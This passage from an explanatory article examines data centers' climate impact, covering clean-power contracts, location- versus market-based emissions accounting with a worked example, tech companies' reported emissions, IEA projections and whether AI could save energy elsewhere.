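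These plants also show that the two worries Haystack's respondents raised can conflict. A data center that makes its own power doesn't add to PJM's shortage, so it puts less pressure on its neighbors' bills. But it may cause more CO₂ emissions than if it used the grid, and it releases air pollution near those neighbors.

### Clean-power contracts and two ways of counting

Technology companies also signed 40% of all corporate contracts to buy renewable electricity in 2025, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026). Conditional agreements between data center operators and developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year. The renewable contracts matter more this decade, because a conditional agreement may never lead to a reactor.

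The effect of these contracts on a company's reported emissions depends on the accounting method. Location-based accounting multiplies the company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the local grid. Market-based accounting credits the company for the clean power it buys, even if that power is generated in another place or at another time of day.

For example, a data center uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner buys that amount from a solar farm that produces 300 MWh an hour for eight hours a day. If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the data center's location-based emissions are 960 tonnes a day, but its market-based emissions are zero. If purchases are matched to use hour by hour, the solar farm covers only the eight daytime hours, or 800 MWh, and the remaining 1,600 MWh causes 640 tonnes of emissions.

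None of these figures shows what the contract changed. If the solar farm would not have existed without the buyer, its surplus daytime power replaces power from other plants and reduces emissions there. If someone would have built it anyway, the contract changes little except who gets the credit. Market-based accounting credits the buyer in either case, while location-based accounting leaves the contract out entirely. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the most widely used accounting standard, proposed that market-based claims match the hour and region in which a company uses power.

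The choice of method makes a large difference for the biggest companies. For 2024, Google reported about 3 million tonnes of emissions from electricity under the market-based method and roughly 11 million under the location-based method. Its data centers used 27% more electricity than the year before, but their reported energy emissions fell 12% under the market-based method. The contracts probably helped, but the grids that supplied Google still had to produce all of the extra power.

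Making the chips, steel and concrete for data centers also releases CO₂, and a company that is building quickly buys a lot of all three. Microsoft's total emissions in its 2024 financial year were about 23% higher than in 2020, mostly because of growth in AI and cloud computing. Amazon's rose by 6% in 2024 to about 68 million tonnes, although that includes its delivery business. Neither figure isolates AI, but both companies' emissions were rising despite their promises to cut them sharply.

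The IEA expects global data center emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would still be only about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector, so data centers are not one of the main causes of climate change.

### Whether AI could cut emissions elsewhere

AI might save more energy in the rest of the economy than data centers use. It can adjust heating and cooling in buildings, find wasted energy in factories and help grid operators get more from existing power lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Data centers may use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3.4 exajoules, so the possible saving is nearly four times as large.

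Some of these uses have worked in practice. In 2016, Google reported that an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40%. In a 2023 test with American Airlines, pilots used AI forecasts to avoid air in which planes leave contrails, thin clouds that trap heat. Satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails, but the test covered only 70 flights.

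However, AI could save those 13 exajoules only if companies removed the barriers to using it. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle, and much of their equipment isn't connected to a computer network. Companies are also building most of the new data centers for large models, but many of the savings need only fairly small, specialized systems, which a factory could use even if nobody built another gigawatt-scale data center.

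Economic growth could also cancel the savings. If AI makes the economy more productive, people will have more money to spend on travel, goods and larger homes, which all take energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, compared with a saving of about 3% if companies overcome the barriers. The two percentages use slightly different measures of energy, but they are close enough that AI could raise or lower total energy use. The IEA found that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. AI's effect on the climate will therefore depend largely on how quickly countries replace coal and gas, including the gas plants that companies are now building for data centers.
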